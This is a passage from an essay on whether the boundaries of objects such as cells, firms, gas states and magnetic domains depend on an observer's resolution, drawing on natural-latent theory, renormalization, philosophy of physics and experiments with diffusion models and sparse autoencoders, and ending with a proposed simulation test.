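The same reasoning gives rough windows for cells, people and firms. The slow variable is the identity of the individual cell, person or firm, and the window closes when the chance that it no longer exists reaches 1.3%. The estimates assume that a red blood cell lasts 120 days, that 0.8% of people die each year, and that half of listed American companies disappear within about ten years, often because another firm buys them.

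| Object | Detail that fades quickly | Time it takes to fade | Window closes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red blood cell | Positions of its molecules and its place in the circulation | Seconds to minutes | 1.6 days |
| Person | Posture and exact position | Minutes to hours | 1.6 years |
| Firm | Today's orders and deliveries | Days to weeks | 10 weeks |

The red blood cell comes closest to the four-state system. Its other lasting properties, such as its age and haemoglobin content, last about as long as the cell, and a learner can include them in the slow variable.

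A person has details that last for every length of time in between. After a month, someone's posture on the first day is irrelevant, but their job, home and any long illness still connect the two observations, so knowing who it is does not account for everything the observations share. A firm is even further from having a clean window, because its staff stay for years on average, while its own survival becomes uncertain by this standard within ten weeks. A learner that records every employee will find no lag at which the firm's identity alone is a natural latent, but one that sees only a register of company names may find one easily, as the learner that records only pair labels does.

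Two learners can share a variable that isn't a natural latent. If the variable can be read from each part, every variable that mediates between the parts determines it. It has to mediate itself only if it is to account for everything the parts have in common. For example, a firm's name appears in its accounts this month and next month, so any model that fully explains the connection between the two sets of accounts determines which firm they belong to, even if the model also has to include the staff list.

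A learner whose smallest unit of time is a century can't use any of these windows, because almost no people or firms last from one of its records to the next. A learner that compares records a nanosecond apart has the opposite problem. It can tell which cell it is looking at, but it can also read the positions of nearly all the cell's molecules from either record, so its mediating variable must encode them too. Identifying one of a body's 30 trillion cells takes about 45 bits. Storing a single bit for each of the roughly 270 million haemoglobin molecules in a red blood cell would take six million times as many.

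The nanosecond learner could reach the window by comparing records a few minutes apart, or about 10¹¹ of its units of time, but it would have to compare the right parts of them. Blood flow carries a red cell out of any given cubic micrometre of a vessel within a fraction of a second, so a learner that compares the same place at two moments will usually be looking at different cells, or at none. To compare a cell with itself, the learner has to follow the cell, which already requires a rough idea of where the cell ends. Jenner, Lang and Chan list this dependence on the choice of variables among the main limitations of Wentworth's theory, since the learner has to find the parts before the theorems can be used to identify what they share.

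## How much of the answer depends on the observer

The natural latent theorems apply only after someone has chosen the parts, and it isn't obvious how much freedom a learner has in that choice. Wentworth thinks the learner has little. His standard example is a sealed box of gas, where soon only a few lasting quantities are useful for prediction. He holds that this is as true for an alien or a superintelligence as for a person, because it results from the collisions in the gas.

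### How long a molecule's position stays useful

A molecule of air is about 0.4 nm wide and travels about 70 nm between collisions. A small error in its position changes the angle at which it bounces, and by the next collision the error has grown a few hundred times. Even an error of a trillionth of the molecule's width grows to its full width after about five collisions, in less than a nanosecond.

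Knowing roughly where the molecule started helps for longer, because it needs time to wander across the box. This takes about five milliseconds in a box one millimetre wide, but would take about half a day in a room three metres wide, if the air were perfectly still. Wentworth's claim is therefore right about the gas, but how long it takes to hold depends on the size of the box and how precise the prediction has to be.

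Martín Soto, an AI safety researcher, asked Wentworth about an observer that cares only where one particular molecule will be. Soto doubted that pressure was a natural variable for this observer, because knowing the pressure doesn't help it predict the molecule's position. Wentworth replied that the position is part of the gas's later state, and that pressure, volume and temperature still summarise all the usable information about that state. Nobody can predict the molecule's position, so no other variable would help this observer more.

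The four-state system used earlier to illustrate natural latents shows when this reply works. The system often switches between the two members of a pair, numbered 1 and 2, but rarely crosses to the other pair. One learner wants to predict the pair and another wants to predict the member number. The table shows how often each learner is right if it knows the current state and makes the best guess.

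| Steps ahead | Pair guessed correctly | Member number guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 90% |
| 5 | 99.95% | 66% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 50% |
| 50,000 | 50% | 50% |

To predict one step ahead, the two learners should keep different variables because their goals differ. At 50 steps, the second learner can do no better than chance, and any learner that can still predict its target does so from the pair. Goals therefore matter most for short-range predictions, before the system has mixed.

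### Sensors, and learners that build new ones

Wentworth added that observers can't choose which variables to track. Their observations limit what they can distinguish, and they can only discard more information. Soto concluded, and Wentworth agreed, that an observer with different sensors, and perhaps one with different goals, may need different summary variables.

Suppose a sealed box holds two gases, and only one of them absorbs infrared light. A learner with a thermometer and a pressure gauge needs the total number of molecules, but one that also has an infrared camera needs the number of each kind. These counts stay constant while everything else mixes. The gas therefore determines which variables can last, but how many of them a learner needs depends on its sensors.

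Wentworth doesn't think this makes learners very different from one another. Some goals favor general intelligence because the learner finds out only late what it needs. He compares this to a game in which players discover the winning conditions halfway through, so until then they do best to gather resources and information. Such a learner picks up many variables in advance and can pick up others when it needs them. Soto added that such learners build instruments. For example, people can't see infrared light, but thermal cameras let them reason about heat almost as if they could see it.

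A learner can infer that a variable exists before it can observe the variable's value. Breeders knew that parents passed something on to their offspring long before anyone sequenced DNA.

One reader of the exchange objected that being able to learn any concept is different from learning it. Some concepts depend on many others, and a learner with limited time will work through those prerequisites only when doing so serves its purposes. The number of possible groupings also grows very quickly with the number of states, from 15 for four states to 115,975 for ten. Most of these groupings are useless for prediction, but a learner doesn't know in advance which ones are useful.

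A learner with a coarse record also has a harder time catching up than one with a fine record, because it needs new hardware, whereas the other only has to calculate.

Soto found Wentworth's expectation reasonable but wanted numbers to support it. He pointed out that there could be a world in which two kinds of learner both do well using models that do not translate into each other. He considered calling a variable natural if it is a good summary for most observers and goals. This definition would require a way to count observers, and it would be of little use if observers turned out to differ widely.

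### Believing in what does not depend on the cutoff

Some philosophers of physics offer a rule for deciding which parts of a theory describe the world. They recommend believing in the entities that lie within the theory's range of validity and do not change with arbitrary choices about how to cut the theory off at short distances. *Can we "effectivize" spacetime?* (2023) calls this view effective realism.

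David Wallace gave an early argument of this kind for quantum field theory. Physicists can make such a theory mathematically well defined by replacing continuous space with a grid, and they can choose from many grids. Once they set a few couplings to match measurements, all the grids give almost the same predictions at large scales. Wallace concludes that there is no fact about which grid is correct, and that we learn about the world only from the large-scale structure the grids share.

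Williams (2017), in *Scientific Realism Made Effective*, shows how the rule separates physics from by-products of the mathematics. If physicists put one type of fermion (a matter particle such as the electron) on a four-dimensional grid in the simplest way, the equations describe 16 types. In better versions, the terms for the 15 extra types shrink as the grid gets finer and depend on how the grid is built. The term for the original fermion does neither, so Williams believes only that one is real.

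A grid also has preferred directions, since it looks the same only after a quarter turn. In one of Williams's examples, the grid spacing is 10⁻³⁵ metres, and their effect at the scale of a proton, 10⁻¹⁵ metres, is at most about 10⁻²⁰. An observer at that scale finds no preferred directions, even though the equations contain them.

The rule also allows composite objects. Nobody can pull two quarks further apart than about 10⁻¹⁵ metres. At larger distances, the things that experimenters prepare, detect and use in explanations are protons and other particles made of quarks. Williams therefore counts protons among the things that exist, and thinks the theory could not serve its purpose if the list included only the smallest constituents.

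This relies on a criterion from the philosopher William Wimsatt, who calls something robust if people can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. Williams's model case is Jean Perrin, who calculated the number of molecules in a given amount of substance from several unrelated experiments. The results agreed, and Perrin took this as strong evidence that molecules exist.

People who accept the rule don't all believe in the same things. *Can we "effectivize" spacetime?* mentions the philosopher James Fraser's suggestion that only correlation functions are robust. These functions are averages that relate the values of a field at separate points, and they are not much like objects.

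The rule is also hard to extend to cells and firms. *Can we "effectivize" spacetime?* points out that the theory of evolution doesn't fit the renormalization group framework, and suggests either widening the rule to cover all theories with a limited range or judging each theory separately. Rivat (2020), in *Effective Theories and Infinite Idealizations*, moves towards the wider rule by arguing that effective theories throughout physics contain built-in limits on where they apply. Ladyman and Lorenzetti, in *Effective Ontic Structural Realism*, list three versions of effective realism, one of which Robertson and Wilson designed for entities whose status is in doubt. Nobody has a flow of couplings to calculate for a firm, so the evidence has to come from independent measurements like Perrin's.

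### Robust within which set of theories?

According to *Naturalness, Wilsonian Renormalization, and "Fundamental Parameters" in Quantum Field Theory* (2018), Williams and Fraser both expect robust features to survive whatever physicists later discover at shorter distances. Laura Ruetsche challenges this in *Renormalization Group Realism* (2022). Past theories made excellent predictions and turned out to be wrong, and she argues that the renormalization group only makes this worry "retreat a level". The method compares theories in one mathematical space, such as all the theories of a particular kind of field, so it doesn't test whether the features would survive if the true theory lies outside that space.

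Fraser concedes that renormalization group results can't refute this kind of scepticism on their own. Physicists expect quantum field theory to fail at distances near 10⁻³⁵ metres. He replies that the method still lets today's physicists explore alternatives in a way their predecessors couldn't. The same limit applies to simpler tests. Varying the couplings of a magnet can show that its domain walls are robust within the set of spin models, but not that a learner whose model has no spins would need walls.

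In *A Problem of Scale*, Ruetsche (2025) raises a more technical objection. Many couplings in quantum field theory have units, and physicists turn them into pure numbers by multiplying by a power of the cutoff energy. The numbers for the irrelevant couplings shrink if physicists use the current cutoff, which falls at each coarse-graining step, but not if they use the starting cutoff throughout. Ruetsche asks why a choice made for convenience should explain anything about the world.

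In Fermi's theory of the weak force, the choice between a falling and a fixed cutoff affects where in the equations a reduction in strength appears, but not the size of what an experimenter measures. At energy E, the strength of a weak process is proportional to G × E², where G is the theory's coupling, so at a tenth of the energy the process is a hundred times weaker. If the cutoff Λ falls with the energy, the pure number G × Λ² becomes a hundred times smaller. If the cutoff is fixed at M, G × M² stays the same, and the whole reduction comes from a separate factor, E²/M².

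Ruetsche's other objection is harder to answer. The usual account leads us to expect only renormalizable theories at low energies, yet Fermi's theory is not renormalizable and works very well. One answer is that an observer can still notice an effect that shrinks at low energies if no larger effect hides it. A muon, for example, decays only through the weak force, so without Fermi's interaction it would never decay.

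### Which grouping rules keep the exponents

Margot Stakenborg, who trained in physics and the philosophy of physics, thinks much more of the answer depends on the observer. In a 2026 essay she argues that people choose how to coarse-grain, that singular limits separate the theories for different scales, and that every observation takes place at some scale. She accepts that the environment strongly constrains what learners find, but expects that different data and scales would lead to different sets of concepts.

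Her first example is entropy. Boltzmann's version counts the microscopic arrangements that fit a macroscopic description. To get a finite count, physicists divide the possible positions and velocities into cells, and in classical physics the size of a cell is arbitrary. Halving each molecule's cell adds Nk ln 2 to the entropy of every state of N molecules, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so the difference in entropy between two states doesn't change. Neither do the temperature and pressure, which depend only on such differences. The choice of macroscopic variables, which Soto and Wentworth discussed, has larger consequences.

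Stakenborg also argues that universality holds across different materials but not across arbitrary coarse-graining procedures. This is true, but the claim covers two very different situations.

Some of the observer's choices change the couplings but not the exponents. In the chain of spins with K = 1, keeping every second spin gives a new coupling of 0.66, while keeping every third gives 0.47. Near zero temperature, the chance that neighbours disagree doubles in the first case and triples in the second. These factors equal b^y, with b = 2 and b = 3, so y = 1 in both cases. The exponent y also sets how fast a magnet's correlation length grows near its critical temperature. That growth doesn't depend on how the magnet is coarse-grained, so every rule that preserves correlations between distant regions must give the same y, whatever the shape of the blocks or the method of summarising them.

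The couplings may not even converge. At the critical temperature of the square lattice, neighbouring spins have a correlation of 0.71. If a learner keeps one spin from each two-by-two block, the correlation between neighbours falls by 16% at each step, to 0.12 after ten steps, so the model never reaches a fixed point with interacting spins. The majority rule avoids this because combining several spins removes some of their individual noise. The learner that keeps single spins can still calculate the exponent for the magnetic field, 1.875, from how fast the correlation falls.

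Other coarse-graining rules erase what the exponents describe, such as the order parameter. This is a quantity, like magnetization, that is zero on one side of a phase transition and nonzero on the other. In some magnets, such as manganese fluoride, neighbouring spins tend to point in opposite directions, so the ordered state looks like a chessboard. Every two-by-two block of a perfect chessboard has two spins up and two down, so the majority rule has to choose each block's value at random, and the coarse record is pure noise.

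Three-by-three blocks preserve the chessboard pattern because each has five spins of one kind and four of the other, and the majority alternates from block to block. A learner using two-by-two blocks could also preserve the order by reversing every spin on a black square before taking the majority.

Some rules for grouping spins destroy locality. Suppose a learner forms groups of nine spins picked at random from across the lattice, and an island of downward spins covers a tenth of it. Each group then contains about one spin from the island on average, and spins from the island form a majority in only one group in 1,100. The island vanishes after one step, however large it is. If the learner groups neighbouring spins, an island with a radius of 100 spacings lasts for about four steps.

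When spins are grouped at random, the total magnetization still vanishes at the same temperature and with the same exponent, because a random sample reflects the overall majority. But the distance between two groups has no meaning, so the coarse model has no correlation length and no domain walls.

Stakenborg is therefore right that the observer's rule matters, but the magnet's structure also strongly affects which rules work. Its spins interact with their neighbours, and its order is either uniform or a chessboard pattern. A learner can discover both facts from correlations in the data, much as the neuron procedure found its clusters without a map. Correlations provide less guidance in a system such as a firm, where the strongest connections may run between staff in one set of records and between bank accounts in another.

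### Parameters that shrink but still matter

Even with a good rule, it isn't always safe to drop the irrelevant parameters. Physicists call a parameter dangerously irrelevant if it shrinks under coarse-graining but large-scale behaviour still depends strongly on it. The standard example is a simple model of a magnet below its critical temperature, whose energy depends on the magnetization m as

energy = −t m² + u m⁴.

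The energy is lowest at magnetization m = √(t/2u). In more than four dimensions, u is irrelevant, meaning that it shrinks as the length scale grows. In five dimensions, each doubling of the length scale halves it. However small u is, halving it at fixed t makes the magnetization 41% larger, and with u = 0 the energy has no minimum. A calculation that sets u to zero because it is irrelevant therefore gives the wrong magnetization exponent in five dimensions, β = 3/4 instead of 1/2.

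In some three-dimensional magnets, the spins can turn in a plane but the crystal slightly favours six directions. Near the critical temperature, this bias shrinks under coarse-graining, and the critical exponents are the same as they would be without it. Well below that temperature, the magnetization settles into one of the six directions, so the magnet can have six kinds of domain with boundaries between them.

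Where two domains meet, the spins have to turn from one favoured direction to another. A gradual turn puts less strain on the links between neighbours, but it leaves more spins pointing in unfavoured directions. The balance gives a wall with a width of roughly

√(J/A) lattice spacings,

where J is the strength of the links and A is the strength of the crystal's preference. If A is 10,000 times weaker than J, the wall is about 100 spacings wide. To a learner whose smallest unit is 10,000 spacings, it is sharp. If A were zero, the turn would spread across the whole sample and there would be no wall.

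A learner that dropped A would predict the critical exponents correctly but miss every domain in the cold magnet. It would miss them because, below the critical temperature, coarse-graining eventually moves the model away from the critical fixed point and towards an ordered one, where the preference grows.

A learner that can adjust its model can look for this danger by halving the small parameter and recalculating. If the parameter is harmless, the change in the prediction becomes negligible as the parameter shrinks. But halving A widens the wall by 41% no matter how small A is.

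### What happens before the limit

Stakenborg's argument about singular limits draws on the philosopher Robert Batterman. A limit is singular if the behaviour at the limit differs in kind from the behaviour approaching it. Ray optics, for example, is the limit of wave optics as the wavelength of light goes to zero. Where curved surfaces focus light into a bright line, called a caustic, ray optics predicts infinite brightness, while wave optics predicts a finite peak with fringes beside it.

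Batterman argues that neither wave theory nor ray theory explains the fringes alone. The fringes are a wave effect, but their arrangement follows the shape of the caustic, which comes from the rays. Stakenborg infers that a learner with the concepts of one theory can't reach the concepts of the other by smooth steps and needs new concepts in between.

Phase transitions raise the same issue. In a magnet with finitely many spins, every thermodynamic quantity varies smoothly with temperature, so a true jump or infinity requires infinitely many spins, which no real magnet has. Batterman takes this to mean that the infinite idealisation is essential to explaining phase transitions.

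The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield accepts that such limits are singular, but replies that the behaviour people want to explain already appears before the limit. For example, the specific heat of a square Ising lattice L spins wide peaks at about 0.49 ln L + 0.2 per spin, in units of Boltzmann's constant. The peak is 2.5 for a lattice 100 spins wide and 9.3 for one 100 million spins wide, which is about a centimetre of atoms. Nobody measures an infinite value, and the infinite lattice is a convenient approximation to a large one. The finite magnet already has domains with walls.

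In the optical case, finite resolution supports Butterfield's reply. Ray optics predicts that the brightness at a small distance x from the caustic is proportional to 1/√x, which is infinite at x = 0. But the average over a detector pixel of width w is finite, at 2/√w in the same units. Wave optics gives almost the same average once the fringes are much narrower than the pixel. So a learner with coarse pixels never measures infinite brightness and can use ray optics without detectable error.

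As Batterman says, a learner with finer pixels needs to include the fringes in its description of a rainbow. But it locates the bright edge to within one fringe of where a learner with coarser pixels does. That edge is a caustic about 42° from the point opposite the Sun, and for raindrops around a millimetre wide, the fringes inside it are a degree or less apart.

Asking how large the correction is can also replace other puzzling limits. Physicists recover Newton's theory of gravity from Einstein's by letting the speed of light go to infinity, and Stakenborg asks what this means when that speed is a constant. In practice, an astronomer can keep the speed of light fixed and calculate the size of the correction. For the Earth's orbit, the square of the ratio of the Earth's speed to the speed of light is one part in 100 million. A singular limit may still separate two theories' accounts of what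 space and time are. That difference matters for what a learner believes, but much less for where it draws the Earth's boundary.

Stakenborg's remaining argument is that observation is never neutral. Physicists built the Large Hadron Collider partly because their theory predicted the Higgs particle, and they used that theory to choose which energies to search. Theories guide which data people collect, but they don't control what the instruments record. Many physicists also expected the collider to find supersymmetric particles, and it has found none so far. Stakenborg's argument is stronger when applied to what nobody looks for. People have so far built instruments to answer their own questions, so agreement among those instruments is weak evidence about what a learner whose smallest unit of time is a century would notice.

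### A checklist for a claimed boundary

Each of these disputes suggests something to vary when someone claims that a boundary belongs to the world.

1. Change the grouping rule. Try blocks of other sizes and shapes and other ways of summarising them, while keeping parts that interact strongly together. The boundary should move by no more than about one block. If it disappears under one rule, check whether that rule has cancelled the order, as two-by-two blocks do on a chessboard, before concluding that nothing is there. If the test uses a model, also halve any small parameter that the model would otherwise drop.

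2. Change the sensor. The new one should work on a different physical principle, because two cameras can share the same mistake. In the 1920s, Hugo Fricke estimated from the electrical properties of blood that the membrane of a red cell was about 3 nm thick, decades before electron microscopes showed a layer a few nanometres across. A boundary that only one kind of instrument finds may be a property of the instrument.

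3. Change the target of prediction. A cell's membrane helps to predict which chemicals get in, how the cell responds to a voltage and what happens when it bursts. A county line helps to predict tax rates and tells a learner almost nothing about tomorrow's weather. Both are useful, but a learner with no interest in taxes has no reason to find the second.

4. Change the time scale. Vary both the interval between observations and how far ahead the learner predicts, and report the range over which the boundary helps. A person's outline helps to predict the air flow around them a second ahead, but not the air flow at the same spot next week, when they will be somewhere else.

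## What trained networks show about resolution

People can't change the resolution of their own senses much, but neural networks are easier to vary. These are programs that learn from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers. Researchers can add noise to a network's input, change the tool they use to examine it, or build it in levels.

### Adding noise to a picture and removing it

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove random noise from images. To generate a new image, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time. The noise level acts roughly like a resolution. If every pixel receives independent noise of typical size σ, averaging over a k-by-k block of pixels reduces the noise to σ/k. A pattern with contrast c therefore stands out only if it is at least about σ/c pixels wide. At a contrast of 0.5, noise of 1 hides patterns narrower than 2 pixels, and noise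 of 4 hides patterns narrower than 8.

According to *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (2025), fine detail disappears in the first few noising steps, while a handwritten digit is still readable. Restoring that detail nevertheless uses a large share of the model's information budget.

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, added noise to 10,000 photographs, ten from each class in ImageNet, and had a diffusion model remove it. They then compared the original and denoised images using a separate image classifier. The classifier's early layers respond to local details and its last layer responds to the class.

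- With little noise, only details changed, such as a leopard's eyes.
- About halfway to pure noise, the similarity in class dropped sharply.
- With more noise than that, the class was different but some details remained. One dog became a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears, and a car's headlights gave their shape to the armrests of a sofa.

To explain the sudden change, the three researchers studied artificial data with a known hierarchy. A class produces two features, each of these produces two smaller ones, and so on for ten levels. Each level has 32 types of feature, and eight different pairs can stand for each type. Only 256 of the 1,024 possible pairs occur, so someone who knows the rules can correct some errors, much as a reader can correct a misprint.

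Let p be the probability that this person assigns to the true type of a feature. One level up, the probability is approximately

p′ = [p² + fc(1 − p²)] / [p² + f(1 − p²)].

Here f = 1/4 is the fraction of pairs that occur, and c = 7/255 is the chance that a wrong pair still stands for the right type. Repeating the step gives a flow, with levels of the hierarchy in place of lengths. The flow has stable fixed points at p = 1 (certainty) and p = 1/32 (a guess), and an unstable one between them at p = 0.29.

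| Levels up | Starting from p = 0.35 | Starting from p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

A small difference in the noise can therefore determine whether the class can be recovered. The chance of recovering a single detail has no such threshold and falls smoothly as the noise increases.

This result doesn't concern edges, because a class has no position in a picture. Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, came closer to studying edges by measuring which parts of a text or image change together. They hid some of the words in 300 passages and had a model fill them in, 50 times for each amount of hiding. The changes came in clusters, which were longest when about 60% of the text was hidden, reaching seven or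 eight tokens (words or parts of words). For 344 photographs, each divided into a grid of seven by seven patches, the clusters were largest when the images were taken 60–70% of the way to pure noise.

The researchers also tested random patterns with long-range correlations but no hierarchy, and the clusters kept growing all the way to pure noise. The peak in real images and text is therefore evidence of hierarchical structure. But the researchers measured the size of the clusters, not whether their edges follow object edges, and a grid of 49 patches is too coarse to trace an outline.

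Objects also take shape at a particular stage of generation. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, global properties such as blue walls become definite at high noise, and local ones such as a cat or a window only at lower noise. *Evaluating the Representation Space of Diffusion Models via Self-Supervised Principles* (2026) found that a diffusion model's internal variables are most useful for classifying images at intermediate noise, because they follow fine detail too closely at lower noise and contain mostly noise at higher levels.

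Khilar (2026), in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, measured the timing more directly, using a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of images 32 pixels wide in ten classes. Khilar paused the generation of 320 images at 12 noise levels and restarted each image 12 times from each level. Below a median noise of 2.4, nearly all restarts agreed on whether the image showed a vehicle or an animal, but they agreed on the exact class only below 1.1. By the estimate above, noise at those levels hides patterns narrower than about five and two pixels, respectively.

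This order may not require any knowledge of animals or vehicles. A simple statistical model containing only each class's average image and the way its pixels vary together predicted, with a correlation of 0.89, when pairs of classes separate. The size of the gap depends on how it is measured. Vehicle-animal pairs separated at about twice the noise level of animal-animal pairs when Khilar counted restarts, but at 5.8 times the level when Khilar used a classifier's scores.

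Khilar also compared two networks with their training data, after correcting for how often each network generated each class. The newer network separated the classes at noise levels about 11% higher than the data did, and the older one at levels about 20% lower. Two networks trained on the same images at the same resolution can differ by around 40%, though the error margins are wide. A comparison between resolutions has to allow for such differences between networks.

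### How many features a network has

A sparse autoencoder changes the resolution at which a researcher examines a network, not the resolution of the network's own data. It is a second network that describes the first one's internal state as a sum of a few features from a long list, called a dictionary. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × penalty for active features,

where λ sets how strongly the autoencoder favours using few features at a time.

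When researchers enlarge the dictionary, one feature often splits into several. For example, a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, splits into features for letters, digits and encoded text. If the splitting stopped at some dictionary size, the network would seem to have a natural level of detail.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for such a size in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They trained eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features on the same layer. The reconstruction error fell with every doubling in size, by 18% the first time and 6% the last.

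Of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary, 657 did not closely resemble any in the smaller one. Adding such features to the smaller dictionary usually improved it, so it had missed some information altogether.

Other features were combinations of simpler ones. If three shapes can each come in three colours, a dictionary can describe them with six features, two active at a time, or with nine features such as "blue square", one active at a time. The penalty favours the nine because fewer are active at once. With ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes, the choice is between 30 features with three active and 1,000 features with one active, so a large dictionary can fill up with combinations.

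To test whether features are combinations of simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder, with only 2,304 features, on the 49,152 features of a large dictionary. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, German and several others. The smaller set accounted for 55% of the variation among the large dictionary's features. A language model that saw only descriptions of the parts picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of basic features.

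Later work suggests that much of the splitting comes from the penalty. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) tested autoencoders on known hierarchies of features. Recovery generally improved with dictionary size and was best at about 65,000 or 131,000 features. One broad feature, for words beginning with "a", became harder to recover as the dictionary grew, then easier. This dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries were as sparse as the largest ones.

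*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a reason for splitting. Training keeps a set of features stable if turning one off leaves the range of the others unchanged. "Animal" and "dog" don't meet this condition, because anything that isn't an animal can't be a dog. Splitting also depends on the autoencoder's design. *Tree SAE* (2026) arranges features in a tree. Compared with an earlier design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, it did better on splitting with about 6,000 features and roughly the same with 49,000.

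*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares the number of features in a network to the length of a coastline, which depends on the length of the ruler. It tested this on a network of 64 neurons trained on three small logical tasks, using autoencoders with dictionaries of 32 to 1,024 features. With a penalty strength of at least 0.1, the number of features in use levelled off as the dictionary grew. At 0.01 it kept growing, and at 10 the autoencoder found no features. Whether the count levels off therefore depends on the penalty strength, which the researcher chooses.

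*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 sparse autoencoder training runs on data made from 256 known features. No run recovered all of them. In the best setting, which had twice as many dictionary entries as true features, an average of 3.6% of the true features had a close match. The reconstruction error was still small, so accurate reconstruction doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right units.

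### A model built by repeated grouping

Renormalising generative models make coarse-graining part of the learner itself. *From pixels to planning* builds them in levels:

1. Describe each small patch of an image by one of a limited number of states.
2. Group neighbouring patches into blocks, as Kadanoff did with spins, and describe each block's pattern by a state at the next level.
3. Repeat until the states at the top stand for whole images, such as a handwritten 7.
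4. For films and sounds, let each state also set the starting state and the path of the level below, so that one step at the higher level covers a sequence of steps beneath it.

As in Friston's recursion, only the parameters change from level to level. The grouping saves space because most combinations of patch states never occur. Four patches with ten states each could form 10,000 patterns, and a level with a state for each pattern would compress nothing.

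The paper applies the method to handwritten digits, short films, birdsong, music and Atari-like video games. It reports that the model learned to play the games expertly from very few examples. However, it deliberately gives no accuracy or performance benchmarks, on the grounds that the method aims to maximise the evidence for a model. It also calls the method's efficient use of data self-evident, which is hard to accept without a comparison.

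The results on digits show that repeated grouping can arrive at a category people use, but only for images that contain a single object. In a scene with several objects, the model represents the place where one object partly hides another as a local pattern of pixels, then as a pattern of such patterns. It can therefore reproduce every visible edge in the scene without representing how many objects there are or which object each edge belongs to. The paper acknowledges that, as a result, the finished model cannot show what the scene would look like if the hidden object moved to the front.

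### Proteins, cells and weather

Networks also learn from data at scales that people can't observe directly. Protein language models learn to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences, without receiving any three-dimensional structures. Yet a simple probe, a small model that predicts a chosen label from a network's internal variables, can identify which amino acids touch in the folded protein. This is probably because amino acids that touch tend to change together as proteins evolve.

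Trained networks have done less well with cells. Geneformer and scGPT were trained on measurements of gene activity in millions of single cells. Without further training, they often separated known cell types no better than simple statistical methods, and sometimes worse.

Weather networks show that a learner can predict an object's behaviour without an obvious variable for that object. Google DeepMind's GraphCast predicts the atmosphere at points about 28 km apart, in six-hour steps. It forecasts the paths of tropical cyclones well, but a separate hand-written program finds the cyclones in its output.

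Probing can't settle whether such a network uses the same units we do. The scientist supplies the labels, so a probe can find a known unit but not an unfamiliar one that the network relies on more. Also, if a network has 1,000 internal variables and the scientist has labels for only 500 items, a linear probe can usually fit even random labels perfectly, so only its accuracy on new items counts as evidence.

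### The network's coarse-graining and the analyst's

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose using renormalization to study how networks work inside. Their agenda has three aims:

1. Find the natural scales along which a network coarse-grains features, during training and in use.
2. Work out which features are relevant at each scale.
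3. Guarantee that fine detail can be ignored at a chosen scale, or at least find ways to detect when it can't.

They distinguish implicit renormalization, which a network carries out as it learns to combine and discard information, from explicit renormalization, which an analyst carries out afterwards. Their main example of implicit renormalization is a diffusion model, while feature splitting in autoencoders resembles explicit renormalization. They want the analyst to set the cutoff by the finest structure the network has learned. Too large a dictionary would split features further than the network does.

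Greenspan and colleagues admit that networks have no obvious direction for coarse-graining and no fixed meaning of "nearby". Parts of an input may be close because they are neighbouring pixels or words, while internal states may be close because the network responds to them similarly. If the analyst's measure of closeness doesn't match how the network's parts affect one another, the coarse description may be unreadable, as with the magnet whose spins a learner grouped at random.

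They want a guarantee that changes confined to the discarded features can't alter a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount. Proving this is much harder than showing that the discarded features usually matter little. Suppose an analyst drops 10,000 features, each of which can shift an output by 0.01 in either direction. The shifts typically add up to about 1 if they are random and independent, but to 100 if they all point the same way.

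The agenda so far is a proposal to build a toy model of renormalization in networks and a general tool based on it. Greenspan and colleagues expect the first guarantees to hold in toy models under restricted conditions, and warn that these guarantees may weaken in realistic models. Success would show which details of a network an analyst can ignore, but not whether another learner would identify the same objects.

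### A direct test of shared boundaries

All this evidence bears only indirectly on whether boundaries survive a change of resolution. The diffusion models learned from photographs people took of things people recognise, and each model learned at every noise level. The autoencoder experiments varied the analyst's list of features but kept the network the same. None of these experiments trained separate learners on the same world at different resolutions and compared the boundaries they found.

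Such a test is feasible in a simulation:

1. **Build the world.** Use a grid of 256 by 256 cells. Include stones, which drift; agents, which seek food and gradually replace all their cells; and teams of agents that are far apart but share a food store. Add decoys, which look like stones but fall apart after a few steps. The simulator lists which cells belong to what, and the learners never see this list.
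2. **Make the records.** Average the world over blocks 1, 4, 16 or 64 cells wide and over periods of 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 steps, which gives 16 kinds of record.
3. **Train the learners.** Train ten networks on each kind of record to predict what comes next, each from different random starting weights. Repeat this for several prediction distances.
4. **Find their groupings without labels.** Change one region of a network's input slightly and measure which of its other predictions change. Group the regions that strongly affect one another, whether or not they are neighbours.
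5. **Compare positions.** Redraw both learners' groupings on the coarser of their two grids and measure how much they overlap.
6. **Try to recover one from the other.** Fit a small decoder that predicts one learner's groupings from the other's internal variables, and score it on new simulated runs. Subtract the score of an equally small decoder that works directly from the other learner's raw record.

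Step 5 needs the coarser grid because a coarse learner can't place an edge exactly. With blocks 4 cells wide, even the best possible outline of a disc with a radius of 10 cells puts an area about a fifth the size of the disc on the wrong side. Step 6 needs the subtraction because a large enough decoder could find any coarse boundary in the finest record, even if the fine learner's model didn't use it.

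The baseline is the overlap among the ten networks trained on the same kind of record. If they overlapped with one another by 90%, and with networks at another resolution by 85%, the change of resolution would have had little effect. If the decoys scored as well as the stones, the method would be detecting visual edges rather than lasting objects. Including teams would test whether a learner can find something like a firm, whose parts are not next to one another.

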